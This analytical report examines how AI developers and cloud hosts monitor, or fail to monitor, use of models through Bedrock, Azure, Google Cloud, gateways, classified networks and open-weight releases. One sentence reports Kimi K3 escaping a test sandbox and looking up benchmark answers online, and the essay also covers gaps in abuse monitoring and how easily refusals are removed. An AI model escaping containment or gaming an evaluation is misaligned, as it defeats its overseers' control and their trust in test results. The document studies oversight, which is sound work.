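Some invented figures show why those missing numbers matter. Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a developer's models in a month, and 1,000 are harmful. The developer's classifiers cover 60% of the conversations. If harmful conversations are equally common in the conversations they cover and the ones they don't, the classifiers check 600 of them. They catch 80% of these, or 480.

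The classifiers also wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations they check. They check almost 6 million of these, so they produce about 6,000 false flags. Only about 7% of the roughly 6,480 total flags are correct.

Now suppose the developer's staff have time to read only a quarter of the flagged conversations, chosen at random. They read 1,620 and find 120 harmful ones. They don't see the other 880 harmful conversations. Of these, 400 were outside the monitored traffic, 120 were missed by the classifiers, and 360 were flagged but not read.

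The software could automatically block all 480 conversations it correctly flagged, but it would also block 6,000 harmless ones, some of which might involve people asking for help. Staff could find more harmful conversations by reading the most serious flags first, provided the software ranks them well. They would find fewer if harm were concentrated in the traffic the developer does not check. If only 200 of the 1,000 harmful conversations fell within the monitored 60%, staff would find about 40.

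Extending coverage would not necessarily help the staff find more. If the developer monitored all 10 million conversations, its classifiers would correctly flag 800 and wrongly flag about 10,000. The proportion of correct flags would stay the same, so if the staff could still review only 1,620 flagged conversations, they would again find about 120. Halving the rate of false flags at the original 60% coverage would let the same staff find about 223.

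## Cloud hosts, gateways and government networks

Much of the traffic that a developer doesn't check never reaches the developer. A toy maker can get Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google instead of Anthropic, and the toy will sound the same. But a different company may then scan children's conversations with the toy, and different people may be able to read them.

### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS runs the models in its own accounts and tells customers that the developers have no access to those accounts.

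Before June 2026, nobody at AWS read the conversations either. Under an earlier version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page in AWS's user guide, software alone looked for breaches of AWS's rules or the developer's. AWS might send developers anonymised figures from its classifiers, but no prompts or answers.

Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted it on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. Anthropic wanted the data to catch new attacks that got past its blocking classifiers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complained that this turned Bedrock into "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". Hospitals that relied on AWS's contract for handling health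 records had to work out whether they needed a contract with Anthropic too. Three days after the launch, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw the model from all users, citing a US export control directive.

AWS has since taken over the review. According to the newer version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, and software examines it. AWS does not share any of this traffic with the developers.

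AWS staff review conversations only where a model's developer requires it, according to AWS's *Data retention*, and most developers don't require it. Anthropic also decides which customers may use its models on Bedrock with zero data retention. So Anthropic has a large influence on whether anyone reads the conversations, even though it doesn't receive them.

The setting that once sent data to Anthropic still exists. AWS calls it a "legacy" mode and says it no longer shares anything, but customers who chose it don't have to change it. They could look at their settings and wrongly conclude that Anthropic is receiving their data.

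Suppose the toy maker uses a Claude model older than Fable 5. AWS's software may scan the toy's conversations, but AWS will not keep them for a person to read unless the software detects an apparent child abuse image. If the software finds a possible breach of the rules, AWS may email the toy maker about it and may suspend the account if nobody answers. Anthropic might learn a little, because AWS's terms have allowed AWS since 16 June 2026 to notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The metadata might reveal an odd pattern of use, but not what the toy said, such as a gruesome bedtime story.

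### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. It says that customers' prompts and completions are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure do not interact with ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. If a toy maker moved from OpenAI's API to Azure, OpenAI could no longer see the toys' conversations, but the company could still write "runs on ChatGPT" on its website.

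Microsoft does its own checking for abuse. When its software detects signs of repeated abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's conversations for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees look at flagged material when necessary. Customers that Microsoft approves are exempt from having their conversations stored or reviewed by people, though software may still check their traffic. If the software finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

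With Claude on the same cloud, by contrast, Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs even under an option labelled "Hosted on Azure", and automatic safeguards can flag content for its safety staff, according to InfoQ (2026). Customers also could not confine the processing to Europe. InfoQ quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, bans Claude on Azure because of this arrangement. For sensitive work, Microsoft offers a version in which Anthropic keeps no data after Claude has answered.

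Google applies its strictest rules to other developers' models that it designates "Advanced AI", including all versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google stores every prompt and output outside the customer's account for up to 30 days, and software or authorised staff may review them. These terms also apply to large businesses whose master agreements normally exempt them from human review, unless Google agrees otherwise in writing.

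What Anthropic receives from Google is less clear. Google tells customers that to use Fable 5 they must share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic tells customers that the retained data "stays in GCP", Google's cloud. Google Cloud confirms it can share logs for some Advanced AI models with certain partners. Both companies could be right if Anthropic examines the data without moving it out of Google's cloud, or one of the pages may be out of date.

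| Model and host | Who scans | Who may read flagged content | Who can get an exemption | Content the developer receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude models older than Fable 5, on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for apparent child abuse images only | Few need one, since AWS keeps so little | None |
| OpenAI's proprietary models, on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, for apparent child abuse images only | Eligible customers who ask for zero retention | None |
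| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, on Bedrock | AWS | AWS staff | Customers that Anthropic approves | None |
| OpenAI's models, on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft staff | Customers that Microsoft approves | None |
| Claude, on Azure | Software that can alert Anthropic | Anthropic's safety staff | Customers with zero retention | At least what the software flags |
| Claude Fable 5, on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Google staff, and possibly Anthropic's | Customers that Anthropic approves | Google and Anthropic give different accounts |

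A monitoring statement would have to name each cloud host, and often the model. For example, "We monitor Claude on cloud platforms" would be roughly true of Azure, false of Bedrock if "we" means Anthropic, and uncertain for Google.

### The Vertex terms and the usage policy

Anthropic used to be clearer about monitoring on Google's cloud. In its March 2024 terms for Vertex AI, Google's service for running models, Anthropic (2024) told customers that it had no access to their prompts or outputs. It did receive "usage data", such as notifications about how much a customer used the service, partly to monitor compliance with its usage policy. A sudden jump in volume might suggest that someone had stolen an account, but volume might not reveal that a toy was describing massacres to children.

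Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now cover Bedrock and Vertex together. Anthropic still has no access to what customers send or receive there, except for its most capable models, whose inputs and outputs it may keep and review. That right is wider than current practice on Bedrock, where AWS does not share this material with Anthropic. The terms no longer include the sentence about usage data, so customers using other Claude models can no longer learn from them what Anthropic receives instead of inputs and outputs.

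Yet the usage policy binds these same customers, and in it Anthropic claims to monitor use, with no exception for clouds. A parent who read only the policy would think Anthropic could check a toy running on an older Claude model through Bedrock. The contract would correct this impression, but the parent has no reason to read it.

Anthropic has other ways to enforce its rules on a cloud, which are useful once somebody has complained. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which also govern Claude on Google Cloud, customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including to verify who they are and how they use the model. Anthropic may suspend a customer that breaks the policy, and the customer must defend Anthropic if a third party sues over the breach.

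Anthropic tells customers with zero retention that its classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to "all traffic". This assurance also needs careful wording. Anthropic applies its policies for the Fable models on every cloud where they are available, but on Bedrock, AWS does the human review that Anthropic requires. For that arrangement, "we require the host to check" would be more accurate than "we check".

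### Vetting the customer

A developer that cannot see the traffic can still find out who its customers are and what they plan to build. OpenAI used to do this before a customer's product went live. By 2021 its guidelines listed uses that it would "almost always" approve and uses that it disallowed, and it had ruled out apps that generated tweets or Instagram posts. It stopped making customers wait for approval and then, in late 2022, stopped requiring them to register apps. The following February, OpenAI told customers that "if we discover" a product that breaks the rules, "we may ask you to make necessary changes". A company that once had to tell OpenAI about its product to get it approved could now sell it until OpenAI found a problem.

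The change made sense because checking every app takes a lot of staff, and a customer can alter its product the day after it passes. Some vetting remains on Bedrock, where AWS requires customers to submit a form before they first use an Anthropic model. A form can show what a company intends to build if it includes that question and the company answers truthfully, but it can't show how the product behaves a year later.

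Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required gateways, the companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, to get its review and approval first. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), an approved gateway must bring its safeguards up to OpenAI's standard, investigate possible breaches, fix problems and enforce the rules consistently. Consistent enforcement ought to mean that a toy maker banned from OpenAI's API cannot regain access through a gateway.

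An app doesn't need this approval from OpenAI merely because it builds a model into its own features. The requirement therefore covers a router for software engineers but not a talking toy for three-year-olds. This distinction makes sense if OpenAI is worried about gateways that hide who is using its models, but it is a poor guide to which products could hurt someone. It is also unclear in some cases, such as a writing app that lets people choose a model from a menu and type whatever they like.

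Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without its approval. It has also clarified that it bars companies owned or controlled by people or organisations in unsupported regions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) explains. A gateway operator that doesn't ask who owns its customers cannot apply that rule on Anthropic's behalf.

### What approval may suggest to outsiders

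If a gateway advertises that OpenAI has approved it, a toy maker could reasonably think that OpenAI has tested its safeguards and still checks that they work. In its policy, OpenAI promises to review a gateway before approving it. It does not promise to review the gateway again later or to publish a list of approved gateways. A parent who hears that the toy uses an "OpenAI-approved service" could make a bigger mistake and think that OpenAI has approved the toy. OpenAI may never have heard of the toy, because the toy maker is the gateway's customer.

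Approving a gateway could also affect OpenAI's legal position, because it goes further than publishing a usage policy. OpenAI examines a particular company and sets conditions on how it protects people. Someone claiming that OpenAI had undertaken to protect the gateway's users could cite this as an affirmative act. They would still have to meet the claim's other requirements, and OpenAI could respond that it reviews gateways to protect its own service.

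OpenAI tells both ChatGPT's users and the makers of third-party apps that it has no obligation to check those apps. A similar sentence next to the gateway rule would help prevent misunderstanding. It would help more if OpenAI also said what its review covers and whether it ever repeats that review.

### Government and classified networks

When a government agency runs a model on a closed network, the developer cannot simply have the logs sent to its office, and its staff may need a security clearance to read them.

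The rules may also differ for government customers. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. Its public policy forbids using Claude for targeting or battlefield management, but an outsider cannot tell from that policy whether a particular agency has agreed to the same prohibition.

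OpenAI must review and approve any use in national security, law enforcement or intelligence. It says these customers must preserve human judgement over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, and must not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance. Neither company explains in its usage policy whether it can observe what happens on a classified network. A reader who sees a ban on mass surveillance could easily assume that the company has some way to detect violations.

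A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the war that began in February 2026, showed how little a developer may know about how its model is used. Newsweek reported in November that American forces had used Palantir's Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It also reported that press accounts blamed the deaths at the school on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

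In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. He could know from a contract or a briefing that a human is supposed to decide. But to know whether someone properly considered this target or just accepted a recommendation, he would need records of the strike or an account from somebody who had seen them. Because he did not know Claude's role, Anthropic's rules could offer the public little assurance about this strike. That doesn't show that Claude was involved, or even that Anthropic had no access to any records.

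A developer that asks for more control may meet resistance. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

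The ruling was about influence, and a company can monitor a model's use without being able to change the model. Even so, an agency that sees a supplier's influence as a threat is unlikely to want that supplier's staff monitoring its use of the model. Developers that want government contracts now have a commercial reason to show that they can neither interfere with the model nor monitor its use, although someone harmed by the model would want them to be able to do both.

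### Whether a developer can blame a lack of visibility it chose

When something goes wrong on one of these routes, a developer can often truthfully say that it could not see what was happening, but it may have accepted that limit when it decided how to sell the model. In June 2026, Anthropic made access to conversations a condition of using Fable 5 on Bedrock, although AWS had never given developers such access before. Anthropic could evidently negotiate for this access when it thought the risk was high enough, but a small developer with less to offer AWS might not have been able to.

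Giving up access can still be the right decision. A hospital has good reasons to keep patients' records away from an AI company, and the Dutch bank would rather do without Claude on Azure than accept Anthropic's role there. If courts held developers liable for every harm they could not see, developers might demand to read far more of what people write. Another company may also be able to do the checking. AWS's staff can review flagged Fable 5 conversations without sending them to Anthropic, which protects the customer's privacy better than the original plan.

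So it matters who was monitoring in the developer's place. If Anthropic sells a model through a host that scans for the relevant harm, has people review what it finds and acts on the results, Anthropic can fairly say that it left the monitoring to a company better placed to do it. Its excuse is much weaker if it knew that toy makers were using the model through a host that did not look for harm to children, and it arranged no other check.

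American law sometimes treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact was highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that sells through Bedrock because hospitals want privacy would not normally meet that test. A developer would be more likely to meet it if it received repeated complaints about a toy maker and then advised the company to move to a cloud where the developer could no longer see its traffic.

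Negligence doesn't require that kind of intent. A family might struggle to argue that Anthropic carelessly monitored conversations it never received, but they could argue that it was careless to supply the model by that route without arranging for anyone to check those conversations. In a state such as Florida, where a foreseeable risk within the defendant's control can create a duty, Anthropic's control over its terms of sale would help the family's case. They would still have to prove breach and causation.

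The excuse is weakest on a classified network, because so few other people can discover a problem. A parent can hear what a toy says and complain, but the victims of an airstrike may never learn that a model was involved, and the people who do know may be forbidden to say so. Before signing, a developer could ask the agency to keep logs, have an independent office with the right clearances review them, and report serious incidents. If the agency refuses, the developer might sign anyway because it expects a less careful competitor to take the contract otherwise. That might be a good reason to supply the model, but it would give the developer no basis for assuring the public that the agency follows the developer's rules.

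## Open-weight models and their derivatives

One guess is that FoloToy, the toy maker that OpenAI cut off, switched to an open-weight model, which OpenAI could neither monitor nor withdraw.

An open-weight model is available as files containing the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the files can run the model with free software that doesn't need to contact the developer. The smaller model in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) takes up about 14 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. (A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe it.) According to the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the smallest models in the Gemma 4 family can run on high-end phones and accept speech. A toy maker could put one in a phone app that talks with a child without sending the child's words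 to anyone. If the app told the child a gruesome story, a parent might be the only person who could notice.

OpenAI acknowledges in its card that once it has released the weights, it cannot add protections to other people's copies or revoke access to them. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, faced this problem when its open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can correct such behaviour in the service it runs, but this doesn't change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

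In its *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4, Google reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" and requires anyone whose licence it ends to delete every copy. Google could ask a website to take a model down, but for a copy on someone's own computer, it would depend on that person to comply.

### What the developer can still see

The most visible figure is the number of downloads. Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models, showed 803,209 downloads of Gemma 4 31B in one month. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announcement reports more than 400 million downloads of all Gemma models since 2024. These figures indicate interest but don't measure use, because one downloaded copy could be used by one hobbyist or installed in a million toys, and a company's automated systems may download the same model many times.

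Developers can also look for public derivatives, the models that other people make by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or distilling the original. Google counts more than 100,000 variants of Gemma. On Hugging Face, uploaders can use the "base_model" field to name the model theirs was derived from. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, does this for its own 9-billion-parameter model. But someone who has removed a model's safeguards can leave the field blank or never upload the modified model.

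User reports could reveal more. Google DeepMind mentions ways for users to flag misuse of Gemma, though a parent would first have to discover that the toy contains Gemma. Developers can also monitor any copy they host. Moonshot offers its Kimi models through its own apps and API as well as for download, so it could scan the conversations of a toy that uses its API but know nothing about an identical toy built on a downloaded copy.

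A licence can give the developer some information about large users. If a company sells others access to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, and the company and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months, the licence requires the company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot could use that agreement to require monitoring or reports. But the clause doesn't cover products that only embed the model in particular features, so a toy maker could probably build K3 into a toy without telling Moonshot.

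### Five hundred model cards

If developers can't watch what happens to a model, the documents they release with it matter more. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched the model cards for words related to twelve kinds of risk from a framework by NIST, the US standards institute, and recorded each model's licence and whether it had a usage policy.

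| What the model had | Number of models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields in the card | 376 | 75.2% |
| A permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| A usage policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety probably overstates how much the cards say about it, because some of the search words are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models. A card that praised a model's coding capabilities could therefore count in both categories without mentioning a danger. Chae and colleagues also complain that many safety sections contain only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and do not describe what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed.

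A toy maker also can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety words a card contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of these words, while Qwen's tended to contain few.

### Why a permissive licence conflicts with a usage policy

A permissive licence lets anyone use, change and pass on a model, usually on condition that they keep certain notices. The most common licence in the sample was Apache 2.0, with 223 models. Chae and colleagues argue that it is incompatible with a usage policy, although it doesn't expressly forbid one. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without limiting the purpose, and its full list of conditions for passing the model on doesn't include obeying a usage policy. A developer that releases a model under this licence and then forbids military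 use is trying to take back some of the rights it has just granted.

Changing a few words would not solve this, because the Open Source Initiative approves a licence as open source only if it doesn't discriminate between fields of activity. A policy on the developer's website may not be a contract either. American courts have generally been sceptical of terms behind a link when the user never had proper notice of them. Chae and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, who doubt that copyright covers model weights at all. If it doesn't, a copyright licence may give the developer little to enforce.

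A developer could require people to accept its policy before they download the model. That would help with the first user, but someone who later gets a copy elsewhere, with only the Apache licence attached, may never have agreed to the policy.

Developers have made quite different choices:

| Model | Licence | Rules on use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | A separate usage policy |
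| Meta's Llama 4 | Meta's own | A usage policy inside the licence; a breach can end the licence |
| Google's earlier Gemma models | Google's own terms | A prohibited-use policy that the terms incorporate |
| Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence |
| Alibaba's Qwen models | Mostly Apache 2.0 | A usage policy on a website |
| DeepSeek's distilled models | MIT, plus the licence of the model each was built on | Whatever the original model's licence requires |
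| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Users must obey the law |

Chae and colleagues did not count Qwen's usage policy because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so counting the policy would have raised the share of models with one from 21.2% to about 40%. They were right to leave it out, since a rule can't do much if the person downloading the model never sees it. Alibaba also states in *Model Governance* that Qwen "must not be used to cause harm", but this is on its corporate website, where a journalist may well find it before a toy maker does.

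DeepSeek's licence agreement has an attachment that restricts uses, including military ones. But its distilled models, smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, come under both the MIT licence and the licence of whichever model DeepSeek started from. A company that read only the MIT licence, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, could miss restrictions in the original model's licence.

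Google has loosened its terms since the study. In January, Gemma supplied 17 of the 106 models with a usage policy. In April, Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and said this would spare developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Google could do little to enforce the old terms on private computers, so the practical loss may be small. But it has given up a clear contractual ground for objecting when it learns of a harmful use.

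### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose adapting Apache 2.0 for AI models by adding Meta's usage policy and letting the licensor end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches it. The adapted licence would no longer meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which many developers would dislike.

Their other proposal is a standard safety card. It would name the models that influenced a new model, including any whose outputs it was trained on, because a model can pick up another's refusal patterns without sharing its weights. It would also explain how the developer trained the model to behave safely and whether people or another AI system judged its answers. The card would record how the model responded to harmful requests when testers rephrased them, put them in a role-play or built up to them over several turns. The multi-turn test matters for toys because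 some toys' filters have weakened as conversations went on.

The draft card has tick boxes for the conditions in which the developer expects people to run the model, including one for no monitoring. Another box states that no technical mechanism exists to enforce limits on use. Few existing documents are this direct. The card also warns that its findings apply only to the release it describes, and tells anyone who modifies the model to retest it and update the card.

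Developers would fill in the card themselves and have a strong incentive to make themselves look good, which is an obvious weakness. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by the websites that host models. They also concede that cards can become separated from models as people copy and alter them. To prevent this, they propose digital signatures and machine-readable records that would stay with a model through each change.

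### Which safeguards come with the download

A hosted model has two layers of protection. The first is the model's training to refuse some requests, which is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. The second is the classifiers, logs and reviewers, which are outside the model and stay with the developer.

In the model card for its open-weight models, OpenAI tells businesses that in some contexts they will need "extra safeguards in order to replicate the system-level protections" of its API and products. OpenAI calls the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe.

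Google DeepMind is less direct. Its model card for Gemma 4 says that the company tested the model without safety filters, and it encourages businesses to add safeguards suited to their products. An engineer would understand that Google's filters are not included. But the card also says that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations as our proprietary Gemini models", and a toy maker reading quickly could conclude that Gemma 4 and Gemini offer children the same protection.

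Qwen distinguishes the hosted version of its largest Qwen3.5 model from the download by listing features, such as built-in tools and a longer default limit on how much text the model can handle. A sentence about monitoring would fit beside that list. Moonshot supplies K3 "as is", without any warranty, but this disclaimer doesn't specify which checks are missing. Meta warns in its licence that people who misuse Llama can lose their rights to it, but this warning doesn't explain what a toy maker gives up by running the model itself.

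Developers can also publish tools for monitoring open-weight models. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* describes classifiers that anyone can download and use to apply their own written policy. A toy maker could write a policy for three-year-olds and have a classifier check every answer against it. The company would still need someone to read the flagged answers.

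### A familiar name on a changed model

Someone who modifies a model can remove its safeguards on purpose or damage them by accident. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened models' safety training. A toy maker that trained a model on thousands of bedtime stories to give it a gentler voice could therefore make it more likely to discuss massacres, and might not think to check for this.

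A modified model may keep the original's name, sometimes because the licence requires it. Moonshot AI requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display "Kimi K3" if it uses K3 or a derivative, and makes no exception for derivatives without K3's safeguards. Similarly, the revised Apache licence that Chae and colleagues propose would require anyone who uses a model to make and distribute another to begin the new model's name with the original's. They want people to be able to trace where a model came from, which is sensible, but a parent who sees a well-known name on a box is likely to take it as a sign of quality.

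Copied documents can mislead in the same way. On Hugging Face, a third party's repository called Born carries the model card for Gemma 4 12B, including the line that names Google DeepMind as the author. The card would look the same whether the files were an exact copy of Google's or someone had altered them.

Google's older terms for Gemma dealt with this better. They required anyone who changed the model's files to say so prominently, and did not give anyone the right to suggest that Google endorsed the result. Apache 2.0 also requires notices on modified files, and it permits use of the developer's name only as is reasonable and customary for describing the model's origin. So Google can't easily object under that licence when someone removes Gemma 4's refusals, but it might still object if they market the result as Google's own.

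It is hard to say how often this happens. Williams and colleagues put the number of models on Hugging Face at over 900,000 in 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The 100,000 variants of Google's Gemma include a project for India's 22 official languages, but Google doesn't say how many of them kept their safeguards. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modification had caused concrete harm. That may be because harm is rare, or because investigators seldom find out which model was involved, let alone whether someone had modified it.

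### What a developer owes after release

Some people would say that after release a developer owes the public only honest documentation, because it can't see what others do with the model and they have chosen to run it themselves. The law of undertakings offers some support, since a developer that has never monitored private copies, or suggested that it does, has given nobody a reason to rely on such monitoring. But this position depends on good documentation, which the 500 model cards suggest is often missing, and documentation does little for a child whose parents will never see it.

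Others might expect the developer to track the derivatives it knows about. It could test the most popular ones, ask Hugging Face to remove those that are plainly dangerous, and warn users about the rest. Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, which collects accounts of harm after release and could help here because it doesn't require access to anyone's traffic. Tracking every derivative would be unrealistic. If Google spent ten minutes on each of 100,000 Gemma variants, it would need about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of one person's working time, and people would have uploaded many more by then. A developer that says it tracks derivatives also risks leading people to rely on that tracking, which a court could hold against it. A small promise, such as testing the twenty most-downloaded derivatives every three months, would be safer and more useful to readers.

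The third view is that developers should be more careful before release, because they can't correct a mistake afterwards. OpenAI took some of this care with gpt-oss by fine-tuning malicious versions of the larger model for biological and chemical threats and for cyberattacks. It found that even with its own advanced training methods, these versions did not reach the level it classes as "High" capability. Such a test is a better guide than testing only the published version, because it estimates how dangerous a derivative could become.

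Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve general coding skill. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Forkast had reported that the safeguards on the previous model, K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in an evaluation, and that it completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts.

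The scores on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, which Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, sets out, show what that achieved:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's rival open model on this test to below it, which met Moonshot's stated aim. But the released model, K3.1 Pro, still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3, so someone who wanted to attack a hospital's network would find it much more useful than K3. A standard based on what is already public can also weaken over time, because each release raises the level against which developers compare the next one.

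One large advantage of removing material from a model's training data, rather than teaching the model to refuse, is that removal is harder to undo. People can often undo refusals with little effort, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and train the model on it. A capable group might still manage this. The method is much better suited to preventing help with hacking or biological weapons than to making a model suitable for toys. A model that had never read about violence would understand little history or fiction. The same account of a massacre may also be right for a student and wrong for a three-year-old, and only the company that builds the toy knows who will be listening.

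### Regulating the people who modify models

If the law applies only to a model's original developer, a modifier can undo the safeguards that the law required, and a regulator may have no way to intervene directly. This is an argument for putting legal duties on modifiers too. Williams and colleagues consider requiring them to test a modified model for new dangers and to report serious incidents. The EU's rules make some modifiers responsible but will apply to few of them.

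Regulating modifiers is difficult in practice because they range from students to multinationals, and some are criminals who will ignore any rule. Honest modifiers may not know enough about how the developer trained the original model to judge the effects of their changes. A duty that a large company could easily meet could stop a small one from improving a model for nurses or for speakers of a minority language. Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate modifiers only where a change is likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and a duty would meaningfully reduce it. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules that require original developers to plan for modification, while governments monitor whether modifiers need duties of their own.

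Rules for original developers work less well once the weights are public. A developer can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job submitted through its API, but if it lets people download the weights, it has to act before release, by changing the model or deciding not to publish it. A law that demanded too much could push developers towards withholding their weights, including from hospitals and researchers who want to run models themselves so that nobody else can read what they type.

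Regulators can more easily take action against the maker of a talking toy than against the anonymous person who uploaded the modified model it uses. The toy maker chose that model, has a known name and address, and sells through shops that can remove its products. It can test the toy as a child would use it, whatever model the model card names, and it may be the only company in the chain that can check what the toy says after it is sold.

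## Cases in which people relied on oversight that was missing

A toy maker that could check its own toy may not bother, because it thinks the model's developer already does. Its mistake is a false assurance if four things are true:

- a company's words or conduct suggested that it was protecting people;
- the protection was absent, or narrower than the company had suggested;
- somebody believed in the protection;
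- that person acted on the belief, for example by buying a toy, or left out a precaution, such as hiring moderators.

These conditions are for comparing cases and are not a legal test. Courts disagree about whose reliance must be shown in a negligent undertaking claim, and the FTC can act against a deceptive claim without identifying anyone who was deceived. But belief and action matter to anyone who wants developers to publish clearer statements, because better wording would probably have changed little if nobody was relying on the developer.

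Journalists and regulators can often establish what a company said and did, but they seldom ask the people affected what they believed at the time, so belief is the hardest condition to prove.

### The teddy bear Kumma

By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had given parents some reason to think that it monitored toys built on its models. *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), which OpenAI published on 29 September, sets out rules against exposing minors to graphic sexual or violent content. OpenAI wrote that these rules also apply to companies building on its technology, that it monitors its services for violations, and that it bans the companies it catches. In October, OpenAI published *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), which describes the last stage of its safety work as the one "where we monitor usage and take appropriate actions".

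In mid-November, the consumer group PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which included tests of AI toys. The researchers bought four and could fully test three. The fourth, which its maker advertised as using ChatGPT, could not stay connected to the internet. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In short exchanges, Kumma tended to give a little information about adult subjects and then move on, but in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced sexual topics that the researchers had not raised.

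OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week. FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys for a time. Combs (2025) reports that the company changed the bear after an internal safety audit.

The Kumma bear gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from another developer, Mistral, so OpenAI's classifiers would probably never have received them. Veltman mentions the advice about matches and OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy together without mentioning Mistral. A reader would naturally conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had missed the advice.

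The sexual conversations did go through OpenAI's model. Unless its software had already flagged them, OpenAI's protection was narrower than its words suggested.

There is much less evidence that parents believed OpenAI was monitoring the bear. Many would not have known that OpenAI was involved with a toy. Murray and colleagues could not find the name of the AI model used in the Miko 3 robot on its packaging or product page. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, names OpenAI and Perplexity only in the fine print, among the companies that may receive a child's information. FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

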